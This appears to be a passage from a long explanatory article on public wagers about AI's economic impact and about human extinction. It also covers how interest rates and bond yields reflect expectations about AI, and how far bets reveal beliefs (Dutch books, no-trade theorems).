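| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

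Most of these limits are very wide, but deBoer loses if any one of the 17 conditions fails. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95<sup>17</sup>, or 42%. If they all hold or fail together, the chance is 95%. With 17 independent conditions, each would need to be about 96% likely to hold for deBoer to have an even chance of winning.

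The conditions are not independent. If AI put tens of millions of people out of work, unemployment, labour force participation and office employment would probably all cross their limits at once. Manifold's traders seem to have allowed for this. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be the product of the 17 prices in the table, which is only 8%. The highest that chance could be is the lowest single price, 71%. Manifold's market on all 17 together, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, was at 60% on February 18, 2026, and 61% five days later. These prices are two months older than those in the table, so the comparison is rough, but they are much closer to 71% than to 8%.

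The separate prices may also be too low, because a trader who is certain that a condition will hold gains little by buying at 92% and waiting three years. One trader thought each condition had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories.

That condition is the weakest part of the offer. DeBoer did not define "category", and the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides jobs into both 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. AI could halve the number of interpreters and translators while the rest of the economy changed little. Kling thought deBoer was rash to include the condition, since he could lose if a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

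Other readers complained that the limits were too generous. Unemployment could reach 17% and deBoer would still win. He replied in a comment on Kling's post that unemployment had been 15% a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it "genuinely difficult" to set limits that only AI could break. A limit of 10% would have been a better test of whether AI was destroying jobs, but a severe recession unrelated to AI could have made him lose.

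The productivity condition would probably fail before the GDP condition. The GDP limit looks especially loose, because output could grow by 10% a year for three years, or 33% in total, without breaking it. Productivity is output per hour of work, and its limit of 20% over three years is only about 6.3% a year. Output could grow by 10% a year within that limit only if people also worked many more hours.

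Alexander declined the three-year bet but offered the same bet for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median estimate for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this profound might take a few more years. DeBoer took this as a retreat from an extravagant claim, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The two had not agreed on a bet by February 18.

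Alexander's published forecasts support his explanation. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will last less than three years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then AI might not be doing half of all knowledge work until 2030. He expects GDP to surge in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Even his 2036 offer would therefore have been a bet on somewhat faster change than he thinks most likely, unless a narrower condition failed first.

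Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning if "category" meant something broad. But he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years, so he would have backed deBoer for 2029 and Alexander for 2036. DeBoer and Alexander could likewise have turned down each other's terms while disagreeing about little except what would happen in the 2030s.

### World output until 2044

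Bryan Caplan's other AI bet allows much more time. His opponent is Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if real world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. The bet breaks even if the chance of such a change is about 17%.

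World output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At a more ordinary 3%, it would be 1.8 times as large by 2044. Output is still far from either limit. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period in human history.

Moll's terms rely on official figures, but in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, Caplan will judge what output "conceptually" was. If AI systems were building things in outer space that no government counted, Caplan would try to include them. This prevents Karnofsky from losing because statisticians missed the change he predicted, but he has to trust his opponent to judge fairly. Their terms don't require AI to cause the change, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war or a pandemic halved world output.

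### Productivity in the 2020s

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern have bet $400 on a much smaller change. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reproduces their terms from Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity in private businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Growth at that rate would make an hour of work about 19% more productive by the end of the period. At the 2010s average of 1.1% a year, the gain would be 11%.

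Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives both men's reasons. Brynjolfsson had found that customer service agents became up to 34% more productive when they used a language model. He argues that new technologies follow a J-curve, in which productivity stagnates while companies reorganise, then rises rapidly. The full gains from electricity took about 30 years to arrive, but he expects AI to be much faster because it needs no special hardware or skills. Gordon points out that smartphones and apps brought only modest gains, far smaller than those from replacing horses with trucks. He doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to make much difference to the whole economy.

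Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025. According to Fortune (2026), he has since estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade. He said several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend. On Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, forecasters' estimate of his chance of winning rose from 48% on October 21, 2025, to 66% on August 5, 2026, although only about 14 people had made forecasts.

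If Brynjolfsson wins, AI may not be the reason. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the data are noisy and that recent GDP growth could come from companies' enormous spending on AI infrastructure. Daniel Rock, a colleague who expects him to win, thinks any effect of AI in the current figures probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new to show up. Gordon could therefore lose the bet and still be right that language models have had little effect so far.

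US budget forecasts now depend on the same question as the $400 bet. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began to assume in its forecasts that AI will raise output per worker. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* estimates that mistaking the recent rise in productivity for a lasting one could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

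### Unemployment in 2027

In May 2025 Vasco Grilo, who regards AI as a normal technology, made a bet on US unemployment with David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo promises to donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the monthly rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. These stakes imply a one-in-three probability that the average exceeds 8%.

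Unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2024. By November 2025 it was 4.6%, the highest since September 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). For Manheim to win, the rate would have to rise to about 1.75 times that level. Two months before the bet, the 14 forecasters who had answered Wombat's question *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* on Metaculus had a median forecast of 6.1% and gave about a one-in-four chance of more than 8.1%. By their estimate, Grilo had the slightly better side of the bet.

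Manheim expected AI to take some jobs, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession was increasingly likely. He reasoned that AI companies would either keep doing well, which would suggest that they were displacing workers, or do badly, in which case the stock market would crash. He could win whether AI succeeded or disappointed investors. An unemployment rate above 8% would show that he was right to worry about the economy, but not that he was right about AI.

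A low rate could also hide a real effect. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread job losses from AI, but a 19% employment gap for young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Grilo can win easily even if AI is already making it much harder for some graduates to find work.

The two men have not fully agreed on what to do if the data become unreliable. Manheim suggested choosing an arbiter or cancelling the bet if the government stopped collecting the figures for political reasons. Grilo would by default use whatever rate the official database reports, though he is open to Manheim's suggestion if they both think the figure has changed significantly.

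### An AI crash by the end of 2026

Grilo and Manheim first discussed their bet in the comments on another one, about whether the AI market would crash. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, are two forum members, and this Marcus is a market trader, not Gary Marcus. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026, an implied probability of about 17%. He wins if at least two of these things happen:

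- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

With less than four weeks left, Remmelt is almost certain to lose. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, six times the limit. Even if all their customers left tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have the revenue from the first eleven months of the year.

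Remmelt at one point gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average (0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000). He later lowered this to one in eight, which implied an average loss of $1,250, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. His opponent had put the chance at about 4%, mostly to allow for fraud or turmoil at one of the companies.

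The revenue limits did not match what Remmelt believed. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, and that it would probably come when investors stopped funding companies that were losing billions of dollars a year. Customers might keep paying for their subscriptions even then. He had suggested measuring investment instead, for example by the number of venture capital deals in AI. His opponent objected that interest rates, tariffs or a general market fall could change those figures, and that one large funding round could distort them.

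They settled on revenue as a compromise, and Remmelt got long odds in return. Using revenue made it less likely that something unrelated to AI would decide the bet, but it also left out the kind of crash he most expected. If investors pull out of AI in 2027, he will lose his $5,000 despite being right about most of what he expected.

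## Can people bet on human extinction or on a world where money matters less?

If the AI market had crashed in time, Remmelt could have collected $25,000 and spent it. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can never collect, whatever the odds, because nobody will be left to pay or be paid. People who expect AI to make everyone rich have a milder version of this problem, since they would win their money when they least need it.

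### Paying the believer first

The usual solution is for the doubter to pay now and the believer to repay a larger sum later if the world survives. Econlib (2012) describes a contract in which a person who expects disaster within a dozen years takes $1 today from someone who disagrees. The believer has the use of the dollar until then and, if the disaster doesn't come, repays it with a normal return and a little extra.

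Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known bet on human extinction in January 2017. As Caplan (2017) explains, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI to end the world, although he could not collect.

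Turning $100 into $200 over 13 years requires a real interest rate (interest after inflation) of about 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a prediction that real rates would stay below that level. He thought higher rates were unlikely, but far more likely than the end of the world.

Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival. In a comment on Caplan's post, Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

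Another reader commented that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky can expect to gain if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely. This bet depends on how deadly such an AI would be, while Caplan's also depends on when it arrives.

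### Ten thousand euros until 2028

Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

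Grilo wanted more money for animal welfare. He expected the bet to raise an extra $8,720 on average, which he estimated could improve 71,500 years of chickens' lives.

Doubling money in 3.67 years requires a real return of about 21% a year. Grilo compared this with shares, which have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028. The bet beats shares on average only if his chance of receiving the €20,000 is above 60% (12,000/20,000). He will receive it only if humanity survives and Colbourn is willing and able to pay.

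The same numbers apply to Colbourn in reverse. Having €10,000 now is worth €12,000 in January 2028, and he owes €20,000 only if people survive. He gains on average if he thinks survival is less than 60% likely, so that extinction is more than 40% likely. In general, if an investment would multiply money by *R* over the period, and the believer must repay *M* times the original sum, the break-even chance of extinction is

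1 − *R*/*M*.

| Bet | Paid at once | Due if people survive, before inflation | Time | Real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 19% | Over 39% |

The last column assumes a 5% return on investments. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) notes that doubling his money in under four years is a much better deal for him than his bet with Yudkowsky. He adds that people who fear AI should think he is more likely to lose now than in 2017, because AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected.

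Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo. By the calculation above, he would gain about €2,000 on average. But he also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if the world survived. If he was right about them, *R* is at least 2, and he would profit from the bet even with no risk of extinction. Someone who knows only the bet's terms therefore cannot tell how likely he thinks extinction is.

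### Why not take out a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner objected that the bet with Yudkowsky was just a loan, apart from the publicity, because the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. A commenter on Grilo's post applied this to Colbourn, who could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. A loan that is cheaper than the bet is better for the borrower whether or not the world ends, so someone who expects the world to end should take the loan first.

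Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Grilo added that people who can get cheaper bank loans should take those first, then still accept the bet if it remains worthwhile. The 21% rate Colbourn accepted therefore partly reflects how hard it was for him to borrow.

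Caplan argues that people who expect extinction should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. *You can't really bet on doom* gives several reasons why they might not. Someone who bets on a collapse by 2030 could lose the bet and then die in a collapse two years later. Even people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending little, apart from medical costs. One reader adds that a person who is 95% sure of doom can still sensibly save for the other 5%. Having a normal pension is therefore weak evidence that someone does not expect extinction.

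Guaranteeing repayment is a harder problem. If Colbourn had put €20,000 into a locked account to secure his debt, he would have tied up twice the €10,000 he received, and he could have done more for PauseAI by donating some of his own money. A commenter on Grilo's post made this objection, referring to an argument by Yudkowsky. Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his wealth past the deadline anyway, since he gave humanity an even chance of survival. He could repay the doubter from those savings, but the doubter would have to trust him to do so without a guarantee.

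The bettors could also make the payment due a year after the deadline. The believer could then spend everything before the deadline and, if the world survived, earn the money during the extra year. But this gives the doubter less security, because the believer may have nothing left when the deadline arrives.

Colbourn offered his house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. A court might also treat it as a mortgage with illegally high interest. Holding the stakes in cryptocurrency would require collateral worth much more than the debt, in case prices fell.

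A reader of Caplan's post pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk is connected to his belief. The more certain someone is that the world will end, the less reason they have to keep money or protect their reputation for later. Colbourn said that only "an immoral sociopath" would take advantage of this, and that he valued his reputation more than the sum at stake. Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because Colbourn wanted the money for a cause, and expected to receive 90% of the possible benefit. In December 2026, with 13 months to go, nobody knew whether Grilo would be right.

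Finally, the believer may be paying for publicity, which Colbourn confirmed was his main motive. He wanted people to take the danger seriously and thought a smaller sum would attract less attention. If the attention was worth €2,000 to him in January 2028, the break-even chance of extinction falls from 40% to 30%. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. One commenter objected to bets that lose money but look like statements of belief. Colbourn did not think he would lose money, but his bet combined a forecast, a loan and a campaign donation.

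### Changing the contract

A long bet could be split into successive two-year contracts, with the believer settling each one before the next begins. At 21% a year, Colbourn would owe about €14,600 after two years on the first €10,000. The doubter could stop if Colbourn failed to pay, and both could change the terms as AI developed. But the believer would have to find the money every two years, and extinction would cancel only the payment on the current contract. Each contract would also test a smaller probability, because at a constant annual risk, a 40% chance of extinction in 3.67 years is only about a 24% chance in two.

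After another forum member gave $5,000 to PauseAI's US branch, Colbourn tried a conditional gift deed, a written promise of a gift if a condition is met. He promised the donor $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. The donor published a template in March 2025 for others to use, but did not guarantee that a court would enforce it. If the donation was made that month, the payments amount to a real return of about 21% a year, almost the same as Grilo's bet. Although the deed changes the legal form and the earlier first payment reduces the donor's risk, the arrangement is still a loan that Colbourn repays only if enough people survive.

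Bettors can also pay in advance on a milestone that would come before any catastrophe. One forum member offered to take $50,000 from Grilo and repay $75,000 unless AI could automate the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The repayment added one-fifth for the odds and 4.5% a year for interest. Because the offer stated these separately, Grilo could see that it was worth making only for someone who gave the milestone more than a one-in-six chance. He declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings and because he expected AI to automate most software engineering by then.

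Another proposal is to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a federal moratorium on new data centres before 2030. If the moratorium fails, a believer who bet on it loses money that may soon be useless anyway. If it passes, the believer wins money and expects to live longer. Neither side has to pay in advance, and the opponent does not need an opinion about extinction.

This works only if money would be more valuable after the policy passed. A believer who wants to spend the winnings on AI safety might find that a strong moratorium had made that work less urgent. The money could be most useful if the policy narrowly failed and campaigners needed to try again. The result would also show only whether Congress had passed a moratorium, not whether AI would otherwise have killed anyone.

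### Winning in a richer world

A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If AI made everyone ten times richer, an extra dollar would benefit the winner of a bet less than it would today, even after adjusting for inflation. This changes the odds a sensible bettor should accept.

Suppose a bettor gives an event probability *p*, and let *k* be the value of a dollar if the event happens divided by its value if it does not. If the bettor stakes *a* to win *b*, the bet breaks even when

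*p* × *k* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*.

The implied probability at which it breaks even is therefore

*a*/(*a* + *b*) = *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*).

When *k* is 1, the break-even implied probability is *p*. Suppose instead that the bettor thinks an economic explosion is 40% likely, but that a dollar would then be worth only a quarter as much. The break-even implied probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. Someone who read the odds in the usual way would think the bettor far more sceptical than they are. Extinction is the extreme case. Because *k* is zero, the break-even implied probability is also zero, however likely the bettor thinks extinction is.

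Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. On that assumption, if a boom would double everyone's income, the break-even probability for the 4:1 bet on 15% growth rises from 20% to 33%. The change is the same for both sides, because paying during a boom would also hurt the doubters less. Optimists and doubters can still bet with each other, but the odds alone no longer show what probability separates their views.

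In Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, which implies a probability of about 17%, Karnofsky wins the same $5,000 whether world output quadruples or halves. Caplan says they will adjust the payment for inflation, but not for how rich the winner is. Suppose output would otherwise grow by 80%, and Karnofsky's income follows output. If he expects the change to be a boom, he needs to think it about 31% likely for the bet to be worthwhile. If he expects a collapse, about 5% is enough, because $5,000 would be worth much more to him. The terms do not show which outcome he had in mind.

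### Interest rates as a bet on AI

Anyone who lends money for 30 years gives it up now to get more back later, and benefits only if people are still alive and still want money then. Long before his bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky proposed a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive gold each year until the date they predicted, then pay back twice as much. Robin Hanson objected that the market's prices would just reproduce interest rates, which combine beliefs about the future with people's preference for having things sooner. Yudkowsky later accepted the objection.

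Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turn this objection into a way of forecasting AI. If people expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a coming boom might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

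The economists use the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate *r*:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and *ρ* measures impatience and the risk of death. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. An annual extinction risk of 5% would add about five percentage points to either rate.

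Chow and colleagues tested the connection between expected growth and real interest rates across many countries, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters. Countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates. In their original forum post, they had pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

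Rates have risen since, but not nearly enough to suggest that investors expect explosive growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise. Investors confident of 30% growth within 20 or 30 years would have demanded far higher rates, but he said it was hard to tell from rates whether investors expected growth of 2% or 5%.

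Interest rates are also an imprecise measure of extinction risk, because a small change in an ordinary growth forecast can offset a large difference in beliefs about extinction. With the same values for *ρ* and *σ*, a growth forecast of 1% brings the predicted rate to 2%, which leaves 0.75 points of the 2.75% unexplained. If fear of extinction explained all of that, investors would be putting the chance at about 20% over 30 years. If they expected growth of 1.75%, nothing would be left to explain.

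Some economists dispute whether a boom would raise rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth also brings better and entirely new products. If AI invented things that people badly wanted, a future dollar might be worth more than a present one, so people would save. Chow and colleagues accept this as an exception, though they note that extinction risk would still raise rates. They also agree that uncertainty can lower rates, because people save more when they fear bad outcomes.

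AI could also change who receives income. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which automation transfers wages to whoever controls the AI, and richer households get a larger share. Competition for wealth before that happens could push one-year interest rates to 10–16%. But in a later model by Maresca, rates could fall. If the gains go to shareholders, people who mainly buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and save more, even while the economy grows faster.

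The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Yields, the returns that bond buyers receive, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In a simple version of Chow and colleagues' theory, good news about AI should have raised yields.

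Under a standard model, each release lowered investors' forecasts of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is surprisingly large. The pattern was clear in the three weeks either side of a release, but over six weeks it was no longer significant in one of their two main tests. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after they released open ones, which anyone can download. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller.

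Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation in which investors do expect faster growth. Growth increases tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI makes US debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

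A believer in short timelines who trusts the original theory can still bet on it by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5%, a bond that made a single payment in 30 years would lose about 48% of its value. The believer could profit as soon as other investors came to agree and rates rose, long before AI transformed the world or caused extinction. But the trade loses money if rates fall, and on average it would have lost money on good news about AI in the weeks around those 17 releases.

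## What does a bet reveal about the people who make it?

Anyone who infers a belief from a bet assumes, often without noticing, something about how much the bettor will value money in different futures. Economists have to make the same kind of assumption when they infer beliefs about AI from bond yields. Yet two founders of modern probability theory defined the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept.

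### Belief as a price

Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey* traces the definition to a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar one in lectures in Paris in 1935. Only the mathematician Émile Borel had anticipated them, in a 1924 book review.

De Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a belief of 30%. The person must be willing to take either side, since someone who knew they would be buying could name a price below what they thought the ticket was worth. People who make public bets have already chosen a side, so their odds put only an upper or lower limit on what they believe.

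Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another to avoid a guaranteed loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a claim and its opposite each to degree 0.51. That person would pay 51 cents for a ticket on each. The two tickets cost $1.02 but together always pay exactly $1, so the person loses 2 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

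Forecasts about dates can easily contain the same mistake. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, 20% in the five years after that, and 50% over the whole decade. A bookmaker could sell them the ten-year ticket for 50 cents and buy the two five-year tickets from them for 20 cents each, which leaves them 10 cents down. If AGI arrives within the decade, they collect $1 on the ten-year ticket and pay $1 on one of the five-year tickets. If it doesn't, no ticket pays, so they lose 10 cents in both cases.

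De Finetti called beliefs that avoid this trap coherent. Beliefs are coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability, but they can still be absurd. A flat-Earther who was 99% sure that the Old Bedford River was flat and 1% sure that it was curved would be coherent.

Philosophers disagree about whether the threat of a Dutch book shows that incoherent beliefs are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and would be certain to gain if they and the bookmaker swapped sides on every bet. Another difficulty is that a strict version of the rules gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a mathematician who is 95% sure of an unproved conjecture is incoherent whether it is true or false. Yet the evidence may support exactly 95%, and a bookmaker could exploit that belief only by knowing whether the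 conjecture is true.

### Why people's bets depart from their beliefs

Most people dislike risk, so they want better odds than their beliefs alone would require. Suppose that halving a bettor's wealth would hurt as much as doubling it would please. At even odds, that bettor would have to be 63% sure of winning to stake half of everything they own, but only 50.25% sure to stake 1% of it. Risk aversion therefore does less to obscure a bettor's beliefs when the stakes are small, but other motives have more influence. If someone values the enjoyment of a $100 bet at $20, they can sensibly accept even odds while believing they have only a 40% chance of winning.

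Hedging also changes the odds a person will accept. Hawking bet that Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole so that he would have the consolation of winning if black holes did not exist. A software engineer might bet that AI will take over most programming because the money would be more useful after losing a job. If the engineer thinks this is 30% likely and a dollar would then be worth twice as much to them, they would break even at odds that imply a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. A second engineer, who has a secure job and thinks the same event is 46% likely, would accept the same odds.

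No series of bets on that event could distinguish the two engineers, as long as the stakes were too small to change what a dollar is worth to them. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) treats this as the main problem with inferring beliefs from choices. Tsakas (2023) calls it a foundational caveat, because an observer can identify people's beliefs from their bets only by assuming, independently of the bets, how they value the prizes.

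Some people who bet on AI timelines have already changed careers because of their views on AI. Nathan Helm-Burger, who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet, later offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, he explains that he could not afford a larger stake because he had left a well-paid engineering job three years earlier to work on AI safety. He chose 10:1 odds partly to make a small bet interesting and attract an opponent, so the 91% probability they imply may not be his actual estimate.

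Accepting a generous offer reveals even less about a person's beliefs. Gary Marcus was right to ask readers not to infer his beliefs from his bet with Miles Brundage, which made sense for him whether he thought his chance of winning was 15% or 95%. If both people want only to make money, a more generous offer narrows the range of beliefs that the person making it could hold and widens the range for the person accepting it.

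On March 16, 2023, shortly after two American banks had failed, a pseudonymous Twitter user called James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, replied with his own terms, which Flux reproduces. Medlock would put up one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, against Srinivasan's $1 million, and they would settle in 90 days. Srinivasan was betting that a bitcoin would be worth $1 million by then.

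At the March price, these stakes implied a 97% chance that he was right. But even someone certain of the prediction should have refused the bet and bought bitcoin. A million dollars would have bought about 38 bitcoins, worth $38 million if the prediction came true, whereas the bet would have won him one bitcoin. If the prediction failed, he would still have owned the 38 bitcoins instead of losing the million dollars.

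Srinivasan conceded in early May, about six weeks before the bet was due to end. The Block reports that he paid $500,000 to Medlock and split another $1 million between GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and a bitcoin research centre. Quartz describes the charity's share as Medlock's donation from his winnings, but both reports put the total at $1.5 million. Srinivasan wrote that he had spent the money "to send a provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy.

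A costly signal is persuasive if people who don't believe the message would not pay to send it. Srinivasan's payment is good evidence that he badly wanted people to hear his warning, but poor evidence that he gave bitcoin a 97% chance of reaching $1 million in 90 days. According to Gizmodo, he later said that the rise could take "900 days or even 90 months" and that he was not completely sure of it.

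### Why would a sensible opponent accept?

Even if both bettors care only about money, it is puzzling that they bet at all, because each should treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, gives the example of a speaker who starts a seminar by stating a proposition and offering to bet on it. Anyone in the audience who knows nothing about it will refuse, because the speaker has studied the subject, so only people who have thought of a counterexample will accept. The speaker should realise this and withdraw the offer. Barnett and Besiroglu were in a similar position when they offered their bet to a whole forum, since readers who knew the benchmarks better than they did had the most reason to accept.

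*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which both sides reason this way. Suppose Ana will win $1 from Ben if an event happens and pay him $1 if it does not. There are five possible situations. Ana and Ben both know how likely each one is, but they have different private information about which one they are in.

| Situation | Chance of this situation with the event | Chance of this situation without the event | What Ana knows | What Ben knows |
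|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

Suppose they are in situation 3. Ana knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely (20/30). Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the event only one-third likely. If they think no further, they will both bet, and each will expect to gain about 33 cents. But Ana can reason as follows:

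1. In situation 5, she would know that the event was only 20% likely, so she would refuse the bet.
2. Ben knows this. If they were in situation 4, he would know only that it was 4 or 5, but her acceptance would rule out 5. The event is 75% likely in situation 4, so he would refuse.
3. If Ben accepts, they must therefore be in situation 3, where the event is 50% likely and she can expect to gain nothing.

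Ben can reason the same way about situations 1 and 2. If either person dislikes risk even slightly, the two will not bet. Milgrom and Stokey prove that this holds generally for people who have no other reason to trade and agree on how to interpret new evidence. They say a colleague called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

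Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior beliefs cannot hold different estimates if the estimates are common knowledge. Having the same prior beliefs means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain that the estimates must also be equal if it is common knowledge only that one is at least as high as the other. Bettors therefore don't need to announce exact figures, because two people who openly bet for profit tell each other which of them has the higher estimate.

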